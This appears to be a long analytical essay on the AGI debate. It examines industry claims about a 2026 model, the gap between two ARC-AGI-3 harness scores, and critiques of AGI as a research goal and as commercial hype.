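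Vannacci (2026) took the objection further in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, arguing that language models are known to work by predicting the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain what they do without assuming any intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. People would also lose their claim to intelligence under this standard if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Knowing how a model was trained is also not enough to know how it solves a problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

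The two sides in the exchange agreed on many of the models' test results. They disagreed mainly about what general intelligence is and what counts as evidence for it.

### What the executives said

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his claim in March 2026 in reply to a question about a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman, the host, proposed this as a definition of AGI, though he called it "ridiculous" himself, and asked whether such a system was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

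Huang then explained that Fridman had said a billion dollars but had not said "forever". An AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and the business might close soon afterwards. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His claim was therefore only that a system might have one brief commercial success. This fell short of Fridman's definition, because an app's revenue is not the value of a company, and Fridman had asked for a system that could manage a team and find customers. Headlines repeated "We've achieved AGI" without these qualifications, though Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, added that nobody could agree on what it meant.

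OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later, Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it but not the billion-dollar company. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Marcus prefers a stricter test. He and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, drew up ten tasks to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete. Some of the tasks that Roytburg lists are ordinary, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours. Another, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, raises the standard, because almost no well-educated adult can do it.

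Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful than Huang. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and his thought that it "might be about this model". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

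The charter's definition would have provided a test, since it requires high autonomy and better performance than people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and did the tasks in about half the time. On a test of automating multi-step workflows, it scored 41.4%, which is hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous". Neither score shows that Astra outperforms people without human scores on the same tasks. Astra had therefore not been shown to meet its maker's published definition of AGI.

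Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the question shortly before. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. In the same interview he said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring it would have no significance. These statements are consistent if he means that the answer depends on the definition and matters little. They are still awkward coming from the head of a company whose mission is to build AGI. Aguilera Briones had already observed that Altman questioned the term while OpenAI kept raising money on the promise of AGI.

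Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. He writes instead about "powerful AI" and lists what it could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. Readers can therefore check his predictions item by item, however they define AGI.

### One model, two scores

The most disputed evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It places a system in simple, unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games.

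To take such a test, a model needs a harness, software that connects it to the game. The harness shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. It also determines how much of the earlier play the model can use for its next move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the model's input limit, a technique called compaction.

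| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Astra's two headline scores are 62.7%, under conditions that are equal for all companies, and 99.9%, with its maker's own memory features. A journalist could truthfully report either that Astra had nearly completed the benchmark or that it still fell well short, but it is a mistake to compare scores from different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage, although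 Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On equal terms, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

The Next Web's headline goes too far in the other direction. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol also kept its reasoning and used compaction. If 7.8% is the right starting point, tripling it still gives a score below 25%. The harness therefore explains much of the gap between Astra's two scores, but not why Astra did so much better than Sol. Live Science reports warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's account of the harnesses points instead to what the model could retain between moves.

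Which harness better tests general intelligence depends on what the test is meant to measure. People remember what they tried a moment ago, so a test that removes a model's reasoning after every move could seem unfair. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where it has to decide for itself what to keep. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system with its built-in tools, so they have reason to prefer the adapter. Hendrycks and colleagues might well regard the adapter as another way of hiding a model's lack of memory.

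ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, based on tests with about 500 members of the public. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said on OpenAI's launch page that this was effectively "human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize designed the benchmark to measure the distance to AGI, but it declined to call Astra AGI because it had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

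### AGI without a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not expect any benchmark to settle the question. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, publicised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders could be sure they had succeeded, and its use immediately affected the war. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will be neither as easy to recognise nor as immediate in its effects. They cite the reaction to OpenAI's o3 model, which the economist Tyler Cowen considered AGI and others considered a marginal improvement, because an event as momentous as AGI is supposed to be should have been easier to recognise.

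One analysis sorts definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a fatal flaw in each. Some definitions are about a system's impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. These describe the state of the world, so nobody can test for them in a laboratory. Whether an AI system can replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Other definitions are about a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands causes, and researchers can't readily observe these workings. The most common kind relies on behaviour in benchmarks, which rewards developers for raising scores without making anything more useful.

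The essay's claim is that no threshold of capability will produce sudden economic change. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy, and even during the Industrial Revolution annual growth averaged below 3%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates might offer a check. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, rates after inflation should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. These rates have climbed by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to the rise. He also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases.

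Although interest rates are a useful check on predictions of explosive growth, they are a poor test of whether AGI exists. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, AGI could arrive and leave interest rates almost unchanged.

The argument about danger in *AGI is not a milestone* relies on its distinction between capability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Amodei's description of powerful AI moves from abilities, such as proving theorems, to permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Companies and regulators can withhold these permissions however capable the system becomes, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives to favour oversight.

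Events around Astra support part of this. OpenAI restricted the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users because it had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, Business Standard reports. That threshold concerns whether a system can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them largely by itself. The company also abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Neither decision required determining whether the model was AGI. But the first counts against the broader claim in the essay's subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, because a company can test for a specific ability and may have to act quickly when a model acquires it.

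Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and they want early warning systems for it. They argue that AGI could arrive long before or long after such a process. The technology writer M.G. Siegler took a similar view of Astra. He noted that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising its training, and thought this was arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI.

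### Clear cases of a vague concept

The standard reply to the charge of vagueness is that a concept with blurred edges can still have clear cases. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not. Midnight is clearly night, even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. A machine that could learn any job as a new recruit does, and then do it better than most people, would likewise count as AGI on every definition that sets a threshold.

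This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "AGI" means nothing, but it helps less with the systems people argue about, which are nowhere near either extreme. Dusk also depends on a single quantity, the amount of light, whereas the main definitions of AGI measure different things. Aguilera Briones describes them as separate quantities, not rival estimates of one. A system can therefore rank high by one definition and low by another. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but the same model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve. No human has a profile like that, so comparing Sol with a person doesn't show whether it counts as AGI.

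Aguilera Briones also borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts, which Gallie found in politics, art and morality. Applying such a concept to something partly praises it, so competent people keep disagreeing about the concept however much evidence they share. If "intelligence" is even partly like this, better benchmarks will not bring agreement about AGI, though they may show precisely what a system can do.

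People may still recognise clear cases of AGI in hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can only meaningfully be judged to be AGI once its effects on the world are known. Brockman also expects people to date AGI by looking back, and has already guessed which date they will choose. If the judgement does depend on later effects, nobody could have known on the day Astra was released whether it was AGI.

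## The argument that AGI is a poor goal for research

A goal can be useful even if nobody can tell exactly when they have reached it. Researchers who want to build AGI could therefore accept most of the doubts about benchmarks and thresholds and carry on. The fullest argument that they should aim at something else comes from sixteen researchers at universities, companies and non-profit organisations. In a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. A north-star goal is one overarching aim that guides a whole field. Their argument has four steps:

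1. AI research already suffers from six faults in how it chooses its goals.
2. Treating AGI as the north-star goal makes these faults worse.
3. Specific goals, a variety of goals and wider participation in choosing them would reduce the faults.
4. Pursuing AGI as a single guiding goal conflicts with these remedies, and a better definition of AGI would not remove the conflict.

The second step matters most, because if AGI merely accompanies the faults, giving it up would change little. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say in their conference slides that the pursuit of AGI "catalyzes known issues", which is a limited claim, since a catalyst speeds up a reaction that can happen without it. Showing that AGI has this effect would require comparing research framed around AGI with similar research that is not. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rely instead on examples and earlier criticism of the field,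 so the strength of the case varies from trap to trap.

### The illusion of consensus

People who use the same word tend to assume they have the same goal, so they never argue about what the goal should be. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's sixteen co-authors, discussed the paper with Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* and wondered what people thought Son was talking about. One listener might have imagined a cure for cancer, and another an office without staff.

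The trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe is using a contested term as if everyone had agreed on it. They do not object to contested terms as such. AI researchers also disagree about fairness, which has several incompatible mathematical definitions, but most of them know they disagree, so they argue about it openly.

The paper claims that the vast majority of references to AGI fall into this trap, but it gives only examples, not a count. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers casts doubt on whether the illusion is common among specialists, since respondents knew their colleagues were divided over AGI. The illusion is probably stronger among politicians, investors and newspaper readers than among the researchers the paper addresses.

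The term "AGI" comes closer to causing this fault than it does most of the others, because the illusion of agreement depends on the word. Writers can still avoid the fault. The paper credits Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, with bringing the disagreements into the open.

### Supercharging bad science

If a goal is vague, researchers can design loose experiments and count almost any result as progress. One team reported evidence of "imagination" in a model that could link specific objects with their wider visual context. Without a definition of imagination, no result could have shown that the model lacked it.

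Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe three confusions behind such claims. Researchers mistake a convenient measurement for what they wanted to measure. They treat engineering that works as confirmation of a scientific theory. They also find a pattern while exploring their data, then present it as something they had predicted, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

These habits are older than the fashion for AGI. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, told Hendrix about the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who in the 1990s studied the builders of expert systems (programs based on the knowledge of human specialists). The builders mainly asked whether a system worked, while a scientist would also ask whether it worked for the reasons they had expected. Borhane Blili-Hamelin said in the same interview that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI,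 but he thinks the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. This is plausible, because a vaguer goal gives researchers more ways to describe a result as a success.

Bennett defends AGI as a well-established and rigorous field of research. Blili-Hamelin partly agrees. He told Hendrix he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found thoughtful. A field can be rigorous even if other people use its name for weaker work. Google DeepMind, for example, called AlphaGeometry a milestone towards AGI, although the system only solved geometry problems.

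### Meaningful patterns in simple models

That example comes from *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), in which Altmeyer, Demetriou and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested one way researchers come to see signs of general intelligence. When a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict a fact about the world, such as a city's latitude. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about that fact.

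In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names into language models, including Meta's Llama-2, and used probes to recover the places' coordinates. Their paper went viral with the claim that such models had learned literal maps of the world, though they worded the claim more carefully in a revised version. Altmeyer and colleagues responded by looking for similar patterns in much simpler systems.

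| System | What it received | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained neural network | Noisy coordinates and random numbers | Rough locations of places |
| Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique | Interest rates on US government bonds | The general level of rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates |
| Small network trained to estimate economic growth | The same kind of bond data | The same two quantities |
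| FOMC-RoBERTa, a modest language model | Statements by the US central bank | Information about inflation and interest rates |

The first test used 4,217 places in countries near the top of the world football rankings. For each place, the network received ten pieces of information, including the coordinates with some noise added, along with 490 random numbers. The network had 400 internal units with random settings and no training. A probe fitted to 3,374 of the places could still predict roughly where the other 843 were, which shows that a map can appear inside an untrained network.

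This network, however, received the coordinates in its input, whereas Llama-2 received only names. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that Llama-2's training data, which included Wikipedia, very probably contained coordinates or something close to them. That would explain where the information came from, but Llama-2 still had to store it and connect it to the right name, which an untrained network could not do. A fairer comparison would be an untrained language model that received only the names.

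The last test addressed understanding more directly. FOMC-RoBERTa classifies the central bank's statements as "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" or neutral. Probes could predict inflation from its activations about as well as simple forecasts based on past figures. The researchers then wrote sentences about birds that resembled the bank's statements, such as a warning that falling dove numbers might drift into "dovelation territory". The probe predicted higher inflation from sentences about growing numbers of hawks and lower inflation from sentences about disappearing doves, although the effect was weaker than for sentences about prices.

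The probe had evidently responded to words that, in sentences about birds, have nothing to do with the economy. The test used only ten sentences in each group, and the way they were chosen may have exaggerated the effect. ChatGPT wrote half of them, and the researchers ranked its suggestions by the probe's predictions before choosing by hand. The test also doesn't show that the model confused birds with prices, because a probe reads one pattern in the activations and the model may have recorded the difference elsewhere.

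Together, the tests show that a model does not necessarily understand a subject just because a probe can find information about it in the model. They do not show that large language models lack understanding or an internal model of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues say they are not criticising probes as a method, and they consider them useful for monitoring models. They want researchers to treat AGI as a hypothesis that its supporters have to prove, and to test it in ways that it could fail.

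Their experiments provide less evidence about the effect of AGI as a goal. In Gurnee and Tegmark's case, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues blame the inflated claims on the vague term "world model" rather than "AGI". The experiments also have little bearing on the arguments of 2026, when people who think AGI has arrived point mainly to the exams that models can pass and the mathematical problems they can solve.

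### Presuming value-neutrality

Defining intelligence also means choosing which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers hide this choice from debate when they present their definition as purely technical. One of their examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Its formula gives more weight to simpler environments, whether or not anyone needs help in them, so a system could raise its score by mastering simple games and still be of no use to a nurse.

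Legg and Hutter have a good defence, because they wanted a scale for comparison, and such a scale, like a thermometer, need not reflect what people need. The fault lies in adopting the scale as a target.

The evidence is conceptual and comes largely from debates about human intelligence, which, like AGI, is a concept that combines what people can observe with what they consider desirable. Every research goal involves values, even curing a disease, so this problem does not originate with AGI. But AGI may make the values harder to notice, because a machine that can do everything does not appear to reflect any particular set of them.

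A replacement for AGI can have the same flaw. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, also reject AGI as a guiding goal. They argue that people are specialised animals who feel general only because they cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen plays chess superbly for a human, but a program on an ordinary computer can beat him.

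Their alternative is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn tasks beyond human ability that have "utility". They would measure progress by how fast the system learns. They leave others to define utility and regard the definition as largely separate from their argument. But a laboratory that adopted this goal would have to decide which tasks are useful before choosing what to work on.

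### The goal lottery

Incentives and luck can lead researchers to adopt goals that have little merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this trap the "goal lottery", after Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". Hooker argued that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, revived in the 2010s largely because suitable computer chips had become available.

Their main example is the pursuit of record scores on popular benchmarks. A record can bring a researcher money and recognition, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to how a system performs in use. They are sceptical of the ARC benchmarks for this reason. François Chollet designed ARC to encourage new approaches, but they think it has become another contest, with added publicity. The confusion over GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores supports their point about publicity, although the gap between the scores was useful evidence about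 the model's memory, whether or not AGI is the goal.

Researchers chased benchmark records before AGI became fashionable. In the paper's best historical example, most of the field neglected deep learning for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, and AGI was not the goal. Many AAAI respondents complained that hype drives research directions, but their complaint was about AI in general. There is good evidence that the problem exists, but little evidence of how much AGI adds to it.

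### Generality debt

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that the promise of a general system lets developers postpone decisions about what the system is for. They compare this to technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they take a shortcut. They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, ranging from handling many tasks to performing in ways that surprise people, and cite a finding that most papers don't define the word even when their argument depends on it.

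Mitchell gave Hendrix the example of training data. Developers collect news articles, social media posts, fan fiction about pop groups and pictures of cats, and describe the result as general. Because they haven't examined the collection, they can't predict how the system will behave. Testing is also difficult, because engineers normally check that a product works under standard operating conditions, and a system meant for every environment has none.

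AGI plays a larger part in this trap than in the others because its builders want generality itself. OpenAI decided to restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities after it had built the model, which can be seen as a case of such debt. However, the company had defined its danger threshold in advance, so it had not postponed every decision.

Researchers can also sensibly postpone deciding what a system will be used for. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson argued against building a special-purpose system for each job, and proposed a machine that could be taught any of the thousands of jobs people do. If such a machine is feasible, its builders don't need to choose a use for it in advance, just as a primary school doesn't need to choose its pupils' careers.

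### Do general methods win?

Defenders of generality have a stronger argument from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Training on more data has often worked better than deciding in advance what a system needs to know. Defenders can therefore reply to Mitchell's complaint about unexamined training data that careful selection by experts may be less effective than scale.

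Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but deny that it favours general systems. They distinguish knowing about a field from specialising in it. As computing power grows, they argue, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which made major advances with an architecture and training designed for that task.

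This is a good answer to anyone who cites Sutton in support of AGI, because researchers can use a general, scalable method to pursue a narrow goal. The bitter lesson still counts against one version of the critics' advice, in which experts decide what a system should know before anyone trains it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every possible problem. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything computable. It is much less of an obstacle to AGI with roughly human breadth, because the problems people care about are a small subset of all possible problems and have a lot in common. They acknowledge that training on related tasks can improve performance but warn that unrelated tasks may interfere with each other.

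Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. This is true, but people who want to build AGI would be content with a machine that could handle the same problems.

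General-purpose models have produced specific results. OpenAI, for example, credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because they could attribute any general system's success to internal specialisation.

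These results weaken the suggestion that pursuing generality distracts researchers from useful work, but they do not show that AGI is the best goal. Nobody knows what the same money and computing power would have achieved on narrower problems.

### Normalized exclusion

The last trap concerns who chooses the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI research leaves out affected communities, other academic disciplines and anyone without access to enormous computing power. This exclusion harms people and makes products worse. Image-recognition systems, for example, were still mistaking Black people for gorillas more than eight years after the problem became public in 2015.

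Mitchell told Hendrix that AGI might add to the problem because developers who believe one system will master medicine, mathematics and everything else see no need to consult doctors or mathematicians. Salvaggio added that the field is self-selecting, because people have to be interested in AGI to start working on it and the rewards go to those who already believe in it.

There is strong evidence of exclusion, but it comes mostly from narrower systems such as image recognition, which nobody built as a step towards AGI. Unequal access to computing power is more closely connected to the pursuit of AGI, since the companies pursuing it rely on very large training runs, but it would remain a problem under any goal that required models of the same size. In the case of doctors and mathematicians, the paper links exclusion to the AGI goal through an argument about how developers are likely to think,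 and offers no measurements to support it.

### The three recommendations

The first recommendation is to state goals in highly specific language. Mitchell, who has worked on assistive technology, suggested to Hendrix that policymakers should ask what a technology is supposed to be useful for and how its developers must prove it. Unlike "general intelligence", a goal such as reading medicine labels aloud to blind people without mistakes would pass this test.

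Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and spread its computing power more evenly among them. They cite research that found a variety of approaches helps groups solve problems. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to large models, where ten projects with a tenth of the budget each might all be too small to succeed.

Goldfeder and colleagues share the worry about uniformity and think that the dominance of language models has narrowed the search for alternatives. One of their reasons is LeCun's argument that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is only 37%. The argument depends on errors being independent and a single mistake being fatal, so it underestimates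 models that can check and correct their own work.

Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that more people help choose research goals, including users, data annotators, people affected by the research and experts from other fields. They admit that technical complexity makes this difficult, but argue that outsiders notice problems that specialists miss.

A laboratory could follow much of this advice without giving up AGI as a goal. It could break AGI into specific abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, and consult the people each ability would affect. Pursuing AGI conflicts most clearly with the call for many goals.

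### Could AGI still unify the field?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end with the opposing view they consider strongest, that AGI is a good north-star goal and only needs a better definition. They treat the levels that Morris and colleagues propose as a serious attempt at such a definition, and concede that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still reject the view, for three reasons.

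Their first reason is that people often embrace AGI because they want a single, unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They take this explanation from *Natural General Intelligence* by Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford researcher who was also working at DeepMind when Brain Inspired's *BI 159 Chris Summerfield* (2023) discussed the book. Summerfield argues in it that researchers in cognitive science and AI struggle to learn from each other because they speak different languages.

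Wanting a shared goal is reasonable because it gives researchers common tests and tools, so one group can build on another's results. Even Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, and they want a guiding goal of their own because they think clear measures speed up progress. The system they propose would also count as AGI on many definitions, since it could learn to outperform people at any human task. The two groups of critics agree that AGI is the wrong goal but disagree about whether the field needs a single goal.

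Researchers could in principle share the goal of AGI and pursue it by many methods. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves point out that Summerfield thinks intelligence takes many forms and that the purpose of AI is to help people in their endeavours. The objection that a shared goal imposes a single method is stronger as a description of current practice, in which a few companies have put most of their resources into large language models.

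The second reason is that AGI has acquired a cultural meaning that no definition can remove. Interested parties can attribute utopian or dystopian qualities to it and use them to demand more power and resources. Unlike the first reason, this one applies however well researchers define the term. But it is mainly an objection to the word, and Amodei's substitute, "powerful AI", can attract the same hopes and fears.

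The third reason is that people who pursue AGI often lose sight of human needs. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". Hardly anyone would object to this, so it offers little guidance. OpenAI, for example, already says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The proposed goal is also at least as vague as AGI, so it falls short of their own call for specific goals. They hope that democratic deliberation will make it more specific, but do not explain how a research field would organise that deliberation.

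It is also unclear how many researchers treat AGI as their main goal. Fewer than a quarter of respondents to the AAAI survey's question on priorities put the direct pursuit of AGI first. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that AGI mostly influences the field informally, except at companies that have AGI in their charters. But these companies control much of the computing power that he and his colleagues want to spread more evenly, so persuading academic researchers would not be enough to redirect it.

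## The argument that AGI talk serves commercial interests

The companies that control so much of the field's computing power also have money riding on what people believe about AGI. Several critics think this explains why there is so much talk of it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, make the case at length in a report for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, published a shorter version on the same day. Alex Hanna is a sociologist and Emily Bender a linguist. The argument has four steps:

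1. AI companies gain when investors, customers and governments believe that AGI is near.
2. The companies spread that belief.
3. The belief goes further than the evidence.
4. People should therefore discount what the companies say about AGI, including their warnings about its dangers.

The first three steps amount to a charge of hype. The fourth covers warnings about AGI as well as promises. It rests on the assumptions that warning of AGI's dangers also encourages the belief that AGI is near, and that a claim deserves less trust when the speaker has a stake in it.

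The second step is in little doubt, at least for some companies. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and executives at OpenAI and Nvidia have since claimed that it has arrived. But the critics exaggerate too. The AI Now Institute writes that companies constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but its own references include an article in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts that it will take five to ten years.

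For the third step, the institute relies on the AAAI survey. Besides the respondents' doubts about scaling, it cites the 84% who thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI. Both answers concern methods, so a respondent could have given them and still expected AGI within a few years. The institute also dismisses tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, because they measure only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. That objection is weaker now that OpenAI credits a model with solving a previously unsolved problem. The gap between claims and evidence has probably narrowed since the institute wrote, although Huang's 2026 claims still went well beyond what he could show.

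### What companies gain from the belief

A company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn, so a small chance of an enormous prize can account for most of it. Suppose investors think a company is worth $200 billion as an ordinary software business and $10 trillion if it builds AGI first. If p is the chance they give to AGI, then

value = (1 − p) × $200 billion + p × $10 trillion

If investors put the probability of AGI at 10%, the company is worth $1.18 trillion, and each further percentage point adds $98 billion. The figures are invented, but they show how a company can gain a great deal by moving investors from 10% to 11%, without persuading anyone that AGI is likely.

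Real valuations are harder to interpret. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as an explicit purpose. Anthropic published its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows the industry, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. The expected price is therefore about 15 times annual revenue at that rate. But revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and growth that fast can justify a high price even if investors don't expect AGI.

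Belief in AGI also helps to justify spending on data centres. The AI Now Institute argues that a goal that is always just out of reach sustains investment in computing infrastructure, which favours the few companies that already have the most data and computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments needs investors to believe it will grow much larger, and the prospect of AGI gives them a reason to believe it.

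Governments have paid for similar promises before. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the hope of general advances in AI. Fear of Japanese competition and the prospect of new military capabilities drove the programme, which failed to meet its own goals. The case is a good warning about public spending, but it also shows that inflated expectations of general AI can arise without the term "AGI" or today's companies.

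### Promises with no due date

Ordinary hype fades when a product falls short of expectations and attention moves elsewhere. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that talk of AGI lasts longer because it promises a transformation of civilisation at a date so indefinite that hardly anyone can check the promise now. The paper calls this long-term overpromising "deep hype". It contrasts AGI with insulin, because a product with one narrow use is unlikely to recover easily from failure, whereas the promoters of a technology that might do anything can change the promise and carry on.

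Belsunces Gonçalves lists four uncertainties about AGI itself that keep its promise open-ended: what the term means, what the technology would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money. Five more concern its consequences, including who would govern it and whether people would survive it. Venture capital is well suited to this uncertainty. It funds unproven companies in the hope of exponential growth, its investors bet on technologies that do not exist yet, and some encourage founders to overpromise.

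Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is the most commercially useful kind. AGI seems close enough to require money and light regulation now, but distant enough that nobody can complain it is late. In September 2024 Altman placed superintelligence "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is about eight years, but the phrase could also mean much longer.

Other forecasts fit this description less well. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. Such dates can embarrass forecasters if they turn out to be wrong, although neither outcome would disprove a 50% forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that timelines often shift with funding cycles. OpenAI did raise its $40 billion three months after Altman said that it knew how to build AGI. But a company that frequently raises money will have a funding round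 near almost any statement it makes, and the paper uses selected statements rather than a full list of forecasts and rounds.

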